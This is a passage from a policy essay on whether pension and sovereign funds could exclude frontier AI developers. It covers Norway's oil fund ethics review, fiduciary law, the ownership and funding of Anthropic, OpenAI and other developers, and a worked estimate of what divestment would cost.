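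There is little sign that the exclusions hurt the excluded companies financially. ICAN wants to keep the exclusions, but notes that arms makers have reported record profits and have not lacked capital. It also says the fund's guidelines led to the dismantling of production lines for inhumane weapons, but gives no example.

The spread of the rule is easier to measure. PAX, the Dutch organization that graded technology firms on autonomous weapons, works with ICAN on Don't Bank on the Bomb, a project that tracks the financing of nuclear weapon makers. In January 2022 the project counted 101 financial institutions with policies against investing in these companies, and in a later edition it counted 109, though some of the policies have gaps. In February 2025 it reported that 260 institutions still had substantial dealings with the industry, down from 287 a year earlier. These figures predate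 Norway's reversal, so they don't show whether other funds are now reversing too.

### Caterpillar and the pause

In August 2025, during Norway's election campaign, the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that serviced warplanes used in Gaza. Kirsti Bergstø, the leader of the Socialist Left party, promised not to negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had divested from several companies, according to *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026). On 25 August the fund announced that it was divesting from five Israeli companies and Caterpillar.

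The timing made this look like surrender to an ultimatum, although the Council's recommendation on Caterpillar was dated 2 July, before the story broke. Caterpillar had told the Council that it sold ordinary bulldozers to the US government, that others armoured them, and that it could not easily track its machines after delivery. The Council conceded that it is hard to hold a company responsible for off-the-shelf goods. According to Tjøtta, the deciding factor was that Caterpillar knew these machines were going to the Israeli military.

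Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister, had a specific reason to fear that the large technology companies would be next. The Council had already announced that it would examine those that serve the Israeli military, and these companies know that the military is their customer. Tjøtta names Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, and thinks the minister was right to worry. The Norwegian fund is close to an index fund, holding nearly every listed company in proportion to its market value. The terms of reference for the ethics review warned that it would be harder for the fund to keep investing this way if it could not own the world's largest companies.

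On 4 November, ten weeks after the Caterpillar decision, parliament voted for Labour's proposal to pause exclusions and review the rules. The Conservatives, the Progress Party and two smaller parties supported it. Bergstø accused Labour of betrayal, and Council member Cecilie Hellestveit resigned. Nobody had yet recommended excluding a large technology company.

According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the old criteria still apply in the meantime, but the Council can only tell the Bank about companies that seem to violate them. The Bank can then talk to those companies, vote its shares or sell within its ordinary investment limits. The Council does not publish these assessments, though it still publishes recommendations to lift old exclusions, so for now companies can be removed from the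 public list but not added to it.

### What the Gjedrem committee proposed

The committee delivered its report on 15 October 2026. NHH, the business school where one of the nine members teaches, summarizes the main proposals in *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). When the Council finds a risk of serious ethical breaches, the Bank should generally try engagement first, and it could still exclude the company if that failed. The Council would remain independent and continue to assess risk, but it would no longer recommend measures. The Bank would choose them, and it would still publish each exclusion with its reasons.

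The fund would continue to avoid producers of nuclear weapons, except companies based in a Norwegian ally that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as a nuclear-weapon state, meaning the United States, Britain or France. BAE Systems, the ten American companies and Safran, which works on French missiles, would become eligible again. Larsen & Toubro would stay out because the treaty does not recognize India as a nuclear-weapon state. Airbus contributes to French nuclear missiles but has its legal seat in the Netherlands, so its eligibility would depend on what "based" means.

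Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the committee would leave the coal and climate criteria unchanged but let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. Its reason is that extensive exclusions can narrow the fund's choices and weaken its long-term return. A rule that excluded Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft would be an obvious case for that provision.

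### The paradox

Norway has bought 52 fighter jets from Lockheed Martin, and in 2025 it agreed to buy frigates from BAE Systems for an estimated 135 billion kroner. The fund is not allowed to own shares in either company. Stoltenberg complained to parliament that Norway considered it ethical to pay such companies large sums but unethical to earn much smaller sums from them, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban*. When he received the report, he called it a paradox that the fund "can't invest in the companies that make NATO's nuclear deterrent credible", according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026).

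ICAN replies that a customer pays for particular goods, while a shareholder profits from everything the company does, including making warheads. This answers the point about frigates but is less convincing about the deterrent, because Norway relies on the warheads themselves for its defence. Someone who accepts that reliance will struggle to explain why making them is disgraceful. ICAN avoids this problem by rejecting deterrence altogether. Gjedrem instead considers making nuclear weapons ethical provided the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it, as ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* reports.

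Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, also objected, saying that investing would tell the whole world that these weapons are acceptable. Fawzi Warsame, who leads Labour's youth organization, said the country could not rely on earning money "at the risk of wiping out humanity". There is also a legal objection to ending exclusions in general. LO, the Norwegian trade union confederation, notes that in March 2026 the UN working group on business and human rights judged that removing the option to divest over breaches of international norms is incompatible with the UN's guiding principles. The committee's proposal keeps that option as a last resort, so this criticism applies more to the pause than to the new rules.

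Stoltenberg declined to commit to any of the proposals that day. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the government would make its own proposal after a public consultation on the report. When the review began, the plan was for parliament to vote in June 2027. Until then the interim rules apply and the nuclear weapon makers stay excluded. Labour's usual allies on the left oppose the exception, but it probably has the votes to pass, because Progress supports it and the Conservatives have also called the existing practice a paradox.

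### What a superintelligence rule would run into

The nuclear exclusions probably lasted so long in part because they were cheap. The fourteen companies were together worth about $1 trillion in late 2025, according to Reuters. Anthropic alone was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and each of the largest technology companies is worth more than that. The Norwegian pause suggests that a finance minister will tolerate an ethics rule until it threatens the portfolio's biggest holdings, and that the threat alone may be enough to end the rule.

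A campaign could respond by starting early. Anthropic sold only about a twentieth of its shares to the public in November, so an index that counts only freely traded shares would give it a small weight. Excluding Anthropic now would barely move a fund away from its index, but excluding it after the early investors had sold their shares would move the fund much further. This doesn't work for Alphabet or Microsoft, which are already large. For them, trustees could decide in advance how far the whole ethics policy may take the fund from its index, so that in a costly case they would choose between exclusions instead of suspending all of them. Big companies would then escape exclusion more often than small ones, which is unfair, but in Norway the alternative has been that no company can be added to the list at all.

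Alliance politics would be at least as hard. The Gjedrem exception depends on who makes the weapon, even though the weapon is equally destructive whoever has it. If a fund applied the same exception to superintelligence, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would be acceptable and Alibaba would not. The rule would then be a sanction on Chinese companies and would no longer stigmatize the pursuit of superintelligence. No treaty specifies which states may legitimately build superintelligence, but an American approval system could come to justify the exception, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for Gjedrem.

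Supporters of an exception for allies have a serious argument. If hostile states are going to build superintelligence anyway, a country under an ally's protection has an interest in the ally building it first, and a boycott by friendly investors would affect only the ally. Campaigners can answer that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its makers' allies as well. That will persuade people who fear loss of control, but not those who mainly fear that China will win the race.

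Norway's experience is also a reason to have a fund's owners adopt a clause that mentions superintelligence, even if it takes years, instead of asking an ethics council to stretch a general one. Politicians themselves had made Norway's rule on nuclear weapons, and removing it has required a parliamentary vote, an eleven-month review and a consultation, whereas the Caterpillar case rested on experts' judgment about conduct, and parliament took away their power to make such judgments within ten weeks. The last two major expansions of Norway's criteria came in 2016 and 2021, and the second was based largely on the work of a government-appointed committee. Anyone who wants a superintelligence clause there would have to get it into the government's proposal to parliament before the vote.

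But political backing can disappear. The ministry notes that a unanimous parliament had affirmed that avoiding serious ethical violations was as important an objective as earning returns. The war in Ukraine and a quarrel with Washington then changed what the parties wanted from the fund. A clause adopted while public alarm is high, as it was after the warnings of September 2026, could lose support in the same way once people had calmed down.

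Trying engagement first would suit the developers, who already publish safety policies and employ people to talk to investors. Under the old rules, observation normally lasted four years, as long as ChatGPT has existed. A developer could spend that time in private talks with the Bank and never appear on a public list. If a fund insists on engagement, campaigners should ask it to publish its requests and set a deadline of perhaps a year.

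### What fiduciary duty allows

Most pension funds cannot simply copy Norway, where the state owns the oil fund and parliament can require it to consider ethics. Pension trustees manage money for particular people and owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and prudently in their interest. This duty does not forbid all ethical exclusions, though opponents of divestment often say it does.

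British law is fairly clear about when pension trustees may act on non-financial concerns. In a case from the 1980s, trustees from the miners' union wanted their pension scheme to stop investing overseas and in industries that competed with coal. The court ruled against them, holding that members' best interests are normally their best financial interests. In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think that the members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund.

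A superintelligence rule could satisfy both, depending on how far it reached. Trustees of a British pension scheme would be wise to survey their own members rather than rely on the 64% of American adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll, and to ask whether members would still want the exclusion if it cost them money. Excluding one newly listed developer is unlikely to cause significant detriment, but excluding four companies that make up a large part of the world index might. Trustees who excluded all four with the support of only a bare majority of members would be taking a real legal risk. Many smaller schemes also invest through pooled index funds, from which they cannot remove individual companies, so they would first have to find a fund that follows a different index.

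Ministers can restrict some funds further. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court struck down guidance that told local government pension schemes not to pursue boycotts contrary to British foreign policy, because the minister had exceeded his powers. In 2022 Parliament gave ministers the power to issue such guidance. If a government came to regard American AI companies as part of its defence, it could try to use that power to protect them.

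American law is stricter for private employers' pension plans. Federal law requires the people who run them to act solely in the interest of members and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits, which the Supreme Court has read to mean financial benefits. The Labor Department has changed its guidance on ethical investing from one administration to the next. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting the environmental and social aims of its investment manager, BlackRock, influence its retirement plan. A private plan that announced it was excluding OpenAI because it considered the pursuit of superintelligence wrong would invite a lawsuit.

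Trustees could instead exclude a developer on financial grounds, but a financial argument that justifies selling is a poor basis for a standing exclusion. The danger that a superintelligence destroys the economy is the least useful argument, because a fund that had sold its Anthropic shares would lose everything along with the funds that had kept them. That danger is a reason to vote for safety resolutions or support regulation, which might reduce it. Trustees would do better to cite risks specific to the company, such as the minimum payments for computing that Anthropic disclosed to investors. But the share price probably reflects those risks already, and a trustee who sold because the shares were too risky for their price would have no reason to stay out if they became cheap.

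Lawmakers can solve part of the problem for public employees' funds, which the federal pension statute does not cover. In 2015 California passed a law telling its two largest public pension funds to sell their holdings in thermal coal companies unless doing so would breach their fiduciary duty. The trustees did not have to prove that members disapproved of coal, because the legislature had made the ethical decision. Charities also have more freedom. In 2022 the English High Court allowed two charities with environmental purposes to exclude many investments that conflicted with the Paris climate agreement, even at some financial cost, provided the trustees had weighed that cost reasonably. A foundation set up to reduce catastrophic risks, or a religious charity whose members had condemned the race to superintelligence, could probably make the same case against investing in an AI developer.

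## Finding out who owns and funds the developers

A fund that wants to refuse money to an AI developer first has to know whether the developer is raising any. On most days, investors only trade existing shares among themselves in the secondary market, and the company receives nothing from those sales. It receives money from investors only in the primary market, when it sells new shares or bonds.

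Anthropic's first week on the stock exchange shows the difference between buying shares from a company and buying them from other investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its offering had closed. The total had grown from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion because the banks had used an option to buy another 147 million shares, and about $91.6 billion of this went to the company. Seven technology companies, most of them its suppliers, took part in the $26 billion private sale. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that hedge funds that had missed the offering paid $111.50 a share in the market. None of that money reached Anthropic. A pension fund that bought at $83 and sold in protest that Friday would have made a 7% profit without taking any money from the company.

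Selling existing shares has some effect, because a lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. But investors who don't mind the stigma can buy the cheaper shares the same day. If an investor refuses to buy new shares, the company has to find another buyer or do without the money.

Investors rarely get the chance to refuse a developer money. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author and works from the final prospectus, estimates that Anthropic will keep about $117 billion from the November sales. Mowshowitz had already counted $131 billion on hand. About $71 billion of the company's roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due in the year from the end of September. Anthropic may therefore not badly need investors again for a year or two, whereas OpenAI is asking for money now.

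The table gives the position in early December 2026. The Chinese rows are less certain, because DeepSeek publishes little about its owners.

| Developer | Status | Largest owners | Who holds the votes | Recent new money | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, founders roughly a tenth together | Founders 50.1%; a trust elects most directors | $119.5bn in share sales, including $26bn from technology companies | Suppliers now; share buyers at the next sale |
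| OpenAI | Private; listing expected in the first half of 2027 | Microsoft and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints the board | About $11bn of a planned $20bn, from fund managers and Emirati investors, among others | Anyone asked to join the round; buyers at the listing |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Listed | Index fund managers, the two founders | Founders, just over half | $10bn from Berkshire Hathaway; its own profits | Large private buyers, lenders |
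| Meta | Listed | Index fund managers, Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, a majority | Its own profits, borrowing | Lenders |
| Microsoft | Listed | Index fund managers | No controlling holder | Its own profits, borrowing | Lenders; shareholders could also win a vote |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed in June 2026 | Elon Musk | Musk, a majority | $75bn at its listing | Share buyers, lenders, customers for its computing |
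| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | International funds | A partnership of executives nominates most directors | Its own profits, bonds | Foreign bondholders |
| DeepSeek | Private | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang | Long funded by his hedge fund | Hardly anyone outside China |

### Anthropic

Investors can own much of Anthropic without a say in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its October prospectus, describes five classes of shares. The public bought Class A, which has one vote per share. A company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the filing tells Class A holders they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google, two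 of the largest outside owners, hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters.

The founders do not control the board, though, because their share gives them only three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. The current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth trustee seat is empty.

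A campaign might do better to approach these four people than Anthropic's millions of shareholders. The trustees have reputations outside the industry and can change the majority of the board. But outsiders cannot remove them. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors by majority vote, so trustees who grew comfortable with the race to superintelligence could keep appointing people who felt the same way.

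If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F share, it follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg. Public shareholders could therefore decide a vote if the founders fell out over, say, a pause. Until then, they can only use their votes to protest. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to their company for 90 days.

Suppliers have more practical influence but the least reason to use it. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. AMD, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also took part in that private sale. According to Quartz (2026), the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix had joined Anthropic's previous funding round in May. Some of the money these companies invest comes back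 to them, or to their industry, as orders.

About $12.5 billion of the suppliers' $26 billion was also money they had already promised, paid early. According to Zinner, Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion in financing that Anthropic could still request from it, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion. Campaigners who wanted these suppliers to refuse would have had to reach them before they signed the original agreements. After that, a supplier could refuse only where its contract set conditions, such as delivery milestones.

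The venture capital firms that backed Anthropic early invest money for institutions similar to pension funds. At the offer price, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Bessemer held about $10 billion. Menlo's Matt Murphy told CNBC that the firm's job was "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments", and said it had returned more than $1 billion to each of more than five of its investors. A university or charity that invested in such a fund may own part of a frontier developer without having chosen to.

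Those institutions could tell a venture firm that they won't invest in its next fund if it backs companies pursuing superintelligence. Few will want to, having just made a fortune from Anthropic. Refusing to invest would have hurt far more in April 2024, when Bessemer's investors warned in a memo that they could lose some or all of their money. Campaigners face this problem generally, because a young company's funding is easiest to cut off when hardly anyone has heard of the company. Campaigners who want to act earlier next time should look at AI companies that are still private, because one venture investor told CNBC that he hopes at least six will list at more than $10 billion each in late 2027.

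### OpenAI

OpenAI is private, so it has to persuade each large investor individually. Microsoft held about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board, held about 26%. Both percentages have since fallen because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $852 billion.

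OpenAI's latest round has gone less well. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It now wants no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it lowered both figures because investors were less interested than it had expected. By early November it had received about $11 billion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that Emirati investors and the investment firm Coatue are leading the round. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that the fund manager T. Rowe Price took part in the first instalment and that SoftBank and the venture firms Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz are also in the round.

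The lower valuation costs OpenAI's existing owners little. To raise $20 billion, the company must sell a stake of about 1.6% at a $1.25 trillion valuation, instead of 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. The $10 billion shortfall matters more, but it is only about a twelfth of what OpenAI raised in March. Even in a disappointing round, investors are valuing the company almost 50% higher than they did then.

The evidence doesn't support attributing the shortfall to stigma, even though OpenAI began raising the money in the month when Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that investors objected to the valuation and to how much cash the company needed. Shares in AI companies were also falling sharply at the end of October, because investors doubted that spending on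 data centres would earn an adequate return. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest, but clients could have declined because they feared extinction or because they thought the price was too high.

Anthropic's listing also counts against the stigma explanation. Coxon accused both companies, yet investors gave Anthropic a record sum in November. Some of them may have considered OpenAI uniquely disreputable, but then they were choosing between developers, not rejecting the pursuit of superintelligence. The delay to OpenAI's listing isn't clear evidence of stigma either. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that the company was putting safety first, weeks before the poor demand became public.

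OpenAI's funding round is still open, so investors can still refuse. T. Rowe Price manages other people's retirement savings, and those clients can ask why it bought the shares. OpenAI also plans to approach wealthy individuals and small investors. If any decline because they object to superintelligence, a campaign should ask them to say so publicly, because otherwise their refusal will look like doubt about the price.

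### Units inside larger companies

Investors cannot buy or sell shares in Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs alone. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had its own investors until it merged with SpaceX in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the deal raised SpaceX's value to $1.25 trillion. An investor who wants to divest from xAI because of its models now has to divest from SpaceX's rocket business too.

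Their parents also depend less on outside money. Alphabet said in April that it would spend between $180 billion and $190 billion on capital projects this year, and its search and advertising businesses can cover much of that. But in June it sold $10 billion of new shares directly to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company. According to the Miami Herald, half were Class A shares and half were Class C, which carry no votes. The sale covered only about a twentieth of the year's planned spending, and the paper called it a high-profile endorsement. A refusal from Berkshire might have hurt Alphabet's reputation more than its finances, and campaigners would learn of such a deal only after both sides had signed.

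Developers can also fund their competitors by buying services from them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its supercomputers. A fund that refused to hold SpaceX shares but bought new shares in Anthropic would still help pay for SpaceX's data centres.

### China and the state funds

Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred American investors from funding Chinese developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the draft compute test. This leaves them few investments in China to refuse. But the rules exempt shares that trade on an exchange, so Americans can still buy shares in Alibaba. In 2024, Alibaba bought about a third of Moonshot, a private Chinese developer, so Alibaba's foreign shareholders indirectly own part of a company they could not easily fund themselves.

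This is a legally binding exclusion rule based on computing power, but Washington wrote it to keep a rival behind, and few people in Beijing would feel disgraced by it. The Chinese government has made AI a national priority, so a state bank or fund that refused to support a developer would be going against government policy.

Other governments are buying into American developers because they want access to the technology and hope to gain influence, computing capacity or business for their own economies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI is also working with Emirati partners on a large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves, led an Anthropic funding round with Coatue in February and published the company's next funding announcement on its own website in May (GIC 2026). The managers of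 these state funds have no reason to fear a vote by members.

Norway's fund is a poor guide to how other sovereign wealth funds behave. Norway's parliament debates the fund's ethics in public. The fund also generally cannot buy unlisted companies unless they are preparing to list, so it had little opportunity to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic in their early years, while Gulf and Singaporean funds did invest in them.

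If pension managers refused OpenAI's shares, sovereign wealth funds might buy more of them. The company would still get its money, and fewer of its owners would care what campaigners think. This is a serious objection to targeting private funding rounds. Campaigners can answer that Gulf funds face limits too, since the Emirates need American permission to import the most advanced chips, and officials in Washington could object if a foreign government acquired too much of a company they regard as vital to security. But this answer relies on the American government to intervene, and it would act for its own reasons.

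### What a shareholder can do without control

Many large investors prefer engagement to selling. In June 2026 more than 40 investors tried it with Alphabet through Proposal 11, a resolution asking for a report on how gaps in the company's oversight could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship and the targeting of people. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that the group managed $1.15 trillion but directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, about 0.05% of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund then said it would vote for the proposal against management's advice.

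The investors told Fortune before the meeting that they were unlikely to win. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so no proposal can pass if they both oppose it. The percentage a company announces after such a vote is misleading because it understates support among the other shareholders. If the founders hold 52% of the votes and vote against, a proposal that gets 20% of the total has about 42% of the remaining votes. Campaigners should publish the percentage without the founders' votes, since the company won't publish it.

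Norway's announcement helped the organizers. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the group, said it proved that this was "not Zevin and a handful of investors picking on Alphabet". The announcement came while Norway's rules on new exclusions were on hold, which left voting as one of the few ways the fund could show disapproval publicly. The Anti-Defamation League and an investment adviser, JLens, urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, saying it singled out Israel by citing a Google cloud contract with the Israeli government. A proposal about superintelligence would avoid that dispute, but Alphabet could reply that it already publishes a safety framework.

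The weakness of this approach is that Proposal 11 asked only for a report, which Alphabet could have produced without changing anything else. Shareholder proposals at American companies are also usually advisory, and since November 2025 the US securities regulator has largely stopped reviewing companies' decisions to leave them off the ballot.

Microsoft would be a better place to try for a majority. Each share has one vote, and three index fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together hold about a fifth of the company. A resolution asking Microsoft to publish the conditions under which it would stop training a model could in principle win, and few boards like to ignore a majority of their shareholders. But these managers have become less willing to support social and environmental resolutions in recent years, so the campaign would first have to persuade the savers whose money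 they manage.

Anthropic's shareholders can also sue. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose in its charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over a failure to do this if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. At the $88.91 price, that is about 22,500 shares, which a small charity could afford. The shareholders would probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. But the directors might still have to explain under oath how they had weighed the risk to everyone else.

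An investor has the most influence before handing over new money. A fund manager negotiating to join a private funding round can ask for contract terms that a buyer on the stock exchange could not get, such as a right to see safety test results. So far, the large investors in these rounds seem to have bargained mainly over price.

### How index funds buy without deciding to

Many funds whose trustees have never discussed OpenAI or Anthropic already own shares in the companies behind them, because the funds follow an index and buy whatever shares are on it. Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’* reports an estimate by the Equable Institute that the 25 largest US public pension systems hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in companies it considers AI-related. About 85% of this is in 15 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet,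 Amazon and Meta. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had $65 billion in such companies, more than a tenth of its assets. These figures are a poor measure of how much the funds have invested in superintelligence, because Equable's category is broad enough to include Apple and Tesla and leaves out much of what the funds hold through private investments.

When a company joins an index, every fund that tracks the index has to buy its shares, whatever the trustees think of the company. The funds generally buy them from existing holders, so the money doesn't go to the company. But the purchases give early investors and staff reliable buyers when they want to sell, and investors who know this will pay more for a developer's shares while it is still private. Index funds therefore indirectly help fund developers before they are allowed to buy shares in them.

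A company normally has to trade for twelve months before it can enter the S&P 500, so SpaceX is not eligible until June 2027 and Anthropic is not eligible until November 2027. Other index providers admit very large new companies within days or weeks. Index funds already own part of Anthropic indirectly, through its largest shareholders. Dina reports that Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week of trading. At that valuation, Google's 13.4% stake was worth more than $200 billion, or about 5% of Alphabet's $4.4 trillion market value in June. A pension fund that excluded Anthropic but kept Alphabet would still own part of Anthropic indirectly.

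Index providers could change this for thousands of funds at once by changing their rules. In 2017, after Snapchat's parent company sold non-voting shares to the public, S&P barred newly listed companies with more than one class of shares from the S&P 500. It dropped the rule in 2023. According to Lichtenberg, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class by 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. So index providers will sometimes exclude companies that their customers dislike, but they are reluctant to keep popular companies out for long.

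An easier option for a single pension fund with enough money is to pay a provider for an index built around the fund's own exclusion rule. Trustees would need to do this before their current index adds a developer, or the fund will already own the shares and have to sell them.

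## Estimating what divestment would cost each side

A fund that leaves AI developers out of its index hopes to hurt the companies more than it hurts its own members. Trustees can estimate both costs before they vote. A formula with four inputs covers most of the estimate for the companies.

### Who buys the shares

When a pension fund sells its Alphabet shares, another investor has to buy them. That investor already owned about as much Alphabet as it wanted at the old price, so the seller has to accept a slightly lower one. Because the buyer pays less for the same expected profits, it earns a higher expected return, which compensates it for holding a more lopsided portfolio than it would have chosen.

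The higher return is also the company's cost of capital. If investors expect 10.02% from Alphabet's existing shares, they won't accept 10% on new ones, so the company has to sell a slightly larger stake for every dollar it raises. Its managers should also turn down any project they expect to return between 10% and 10.02%. If enough projects fall into that gap, the company grows more slowly, as the divestors intended.

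Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, accept this reasoning but find that the gap is tiny. They also think the new owners are unlikely to make the company behave better, because the shareholders who objected to its behavior are the ones who sold.

The gap is small when buyers can easily swap one share for another. Holding a bit more Microsoft and a bit less of everything else makes little difference to an investor if their prices usually rise and fall together.

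### The formula

Berk and van Binsbergen compare a market where nobody objects to any company with one where some investors refuse to hold the target's shares and everyone else cares only about risk and return. The target's cost of capital rises, relative to other companies', by about:

extra return = MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe government bonds. V is the target's fraction of the market's value, and γ is the fraction of all investors' wealth held by the excluders. ρ is the correlation between the target's returns and those of other shares, which is 1 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

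Suppose the excluders own 5% of wealth, the AI companies they refuse to hold make up 20% of the market, the premium is 6% and the correlation is 0.85.

1. Everyone used to hold 20% of their portfolio in the target. Now the excluders hold none, so the other 95% of wealth has to hold it all, and their share rises to 20/95, or 21.05%. The increase of 1.05 percentage points is V × γ/(1 − γ).
2. To make room, these investors sell other shares, which carry much of the same risk. The part of the target's risk that other shares can't replace is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%.
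3. Investors want 6% for bearing the market's risk, so they want 6% × 1.05% × 28% for this, which is about 1.8 basis points.

On the $81.3 billion that Anthropic first sold to the public, that is about $14 million a year. At its May revenue rate, the company took in that much in under three hours. The one-off effect on the share price is also small. If investors require a 12% return and expect profits to grow by 4% a year, adding 1.8 basis points to the required return lowers the price by about 0.2%, or 18 cents on an $83 share. The fall would be larger for a company whose profits lie far in the future, but still well under a dollar.

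Berk and van Binsbergen got an even smaller estimate, 0.44 basis points, with excluders holding 2% of wealth, a target making up 27% of the American market, and a correlation of 0.93. They measured that correlation between companies inside and outside an ethical index, and found 0.8 for a narrower group of shunned companies. The 0.85 used here for AI is a guess between the two. Assuming that excluders hold 5% of wealth is generous to the campaign, since that would take more than three funds the size of Norway's.

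One fifth is also a little high. Trackinsight's *iShares MSCI ACWI ETF* lists the holdings of a fund that tracks a leading world index. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up 15.3% of the fund at the end of August 2026, and the total reaches a fifth only with three more chip companies, TSMC, Broadcom and Micron.

The full formula also multiplies by the variance of the target's returns relative to the market's, where variance is the square of how much returns typically swing. Berk and van Binsbergen drop this term because their two groups of shares swing about equally, but AI shares probably swing more than the market. If they swing 1.5 times as much, their variance is 2.25 times the market's and the result rises from 1.8 to 3.9 basis points.

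### How many excluders it takes

The table changes the inputs of the worked example until the cost becomes noticeable. The last column applies the result to $81.3 billion of new shares.

| What changes | Extra cost of capital | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (excluders own 5% of wealth) | 1.8 basis points | $14 million |
| AI shares swing 1.5 times as much as the market | 3.9 | $32 million |
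| The correlation falls to 0.5 | 4.7 | $39 million |
| Excluders own 20% | 8.3 | $68 million |
| Excluders own a third | 17 | $135 million |
| Excluders own half | 33 | $271 million |
| Excluders own 20%, correlation 0.5, swings 1.5 times as large | 51 | $412 million |
| Excluders own 75% | 100 | $812 million |

The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, so the bottom rows are rough. But they are consistent with Berk and van Binsbergen's claim that socially responsible investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Even if AI shares moved independently of all other assets, excluders with 5% of wealth would add only 6.3 basis points.

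The formula can still help campaigners choose whom to target. Suppose that Anthropic alone makes up 1% of the market, has a correlation of 0.5 with other shares and is three times as volatile as the market. Excluders with 5% of wealth would then add about 2.1 basis points to its cost of capital, slightly more than they added for the whole group in the first row, but the fund would give up a hundredth of the market instead of a fifth.

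### What the excluding fund risks

If a fund excludes AI shares that make up a fifth of an index and spreads the money over the rest, its return will differ from the index's by a fifth of the gap between the returns on AI shares and the others. If AI shares beat the others by 30 percentage points in a year, the fund trails the index by 6 points. If AI shares lose half their value while the others lose 15%, the fund comes out 7 points ahead.

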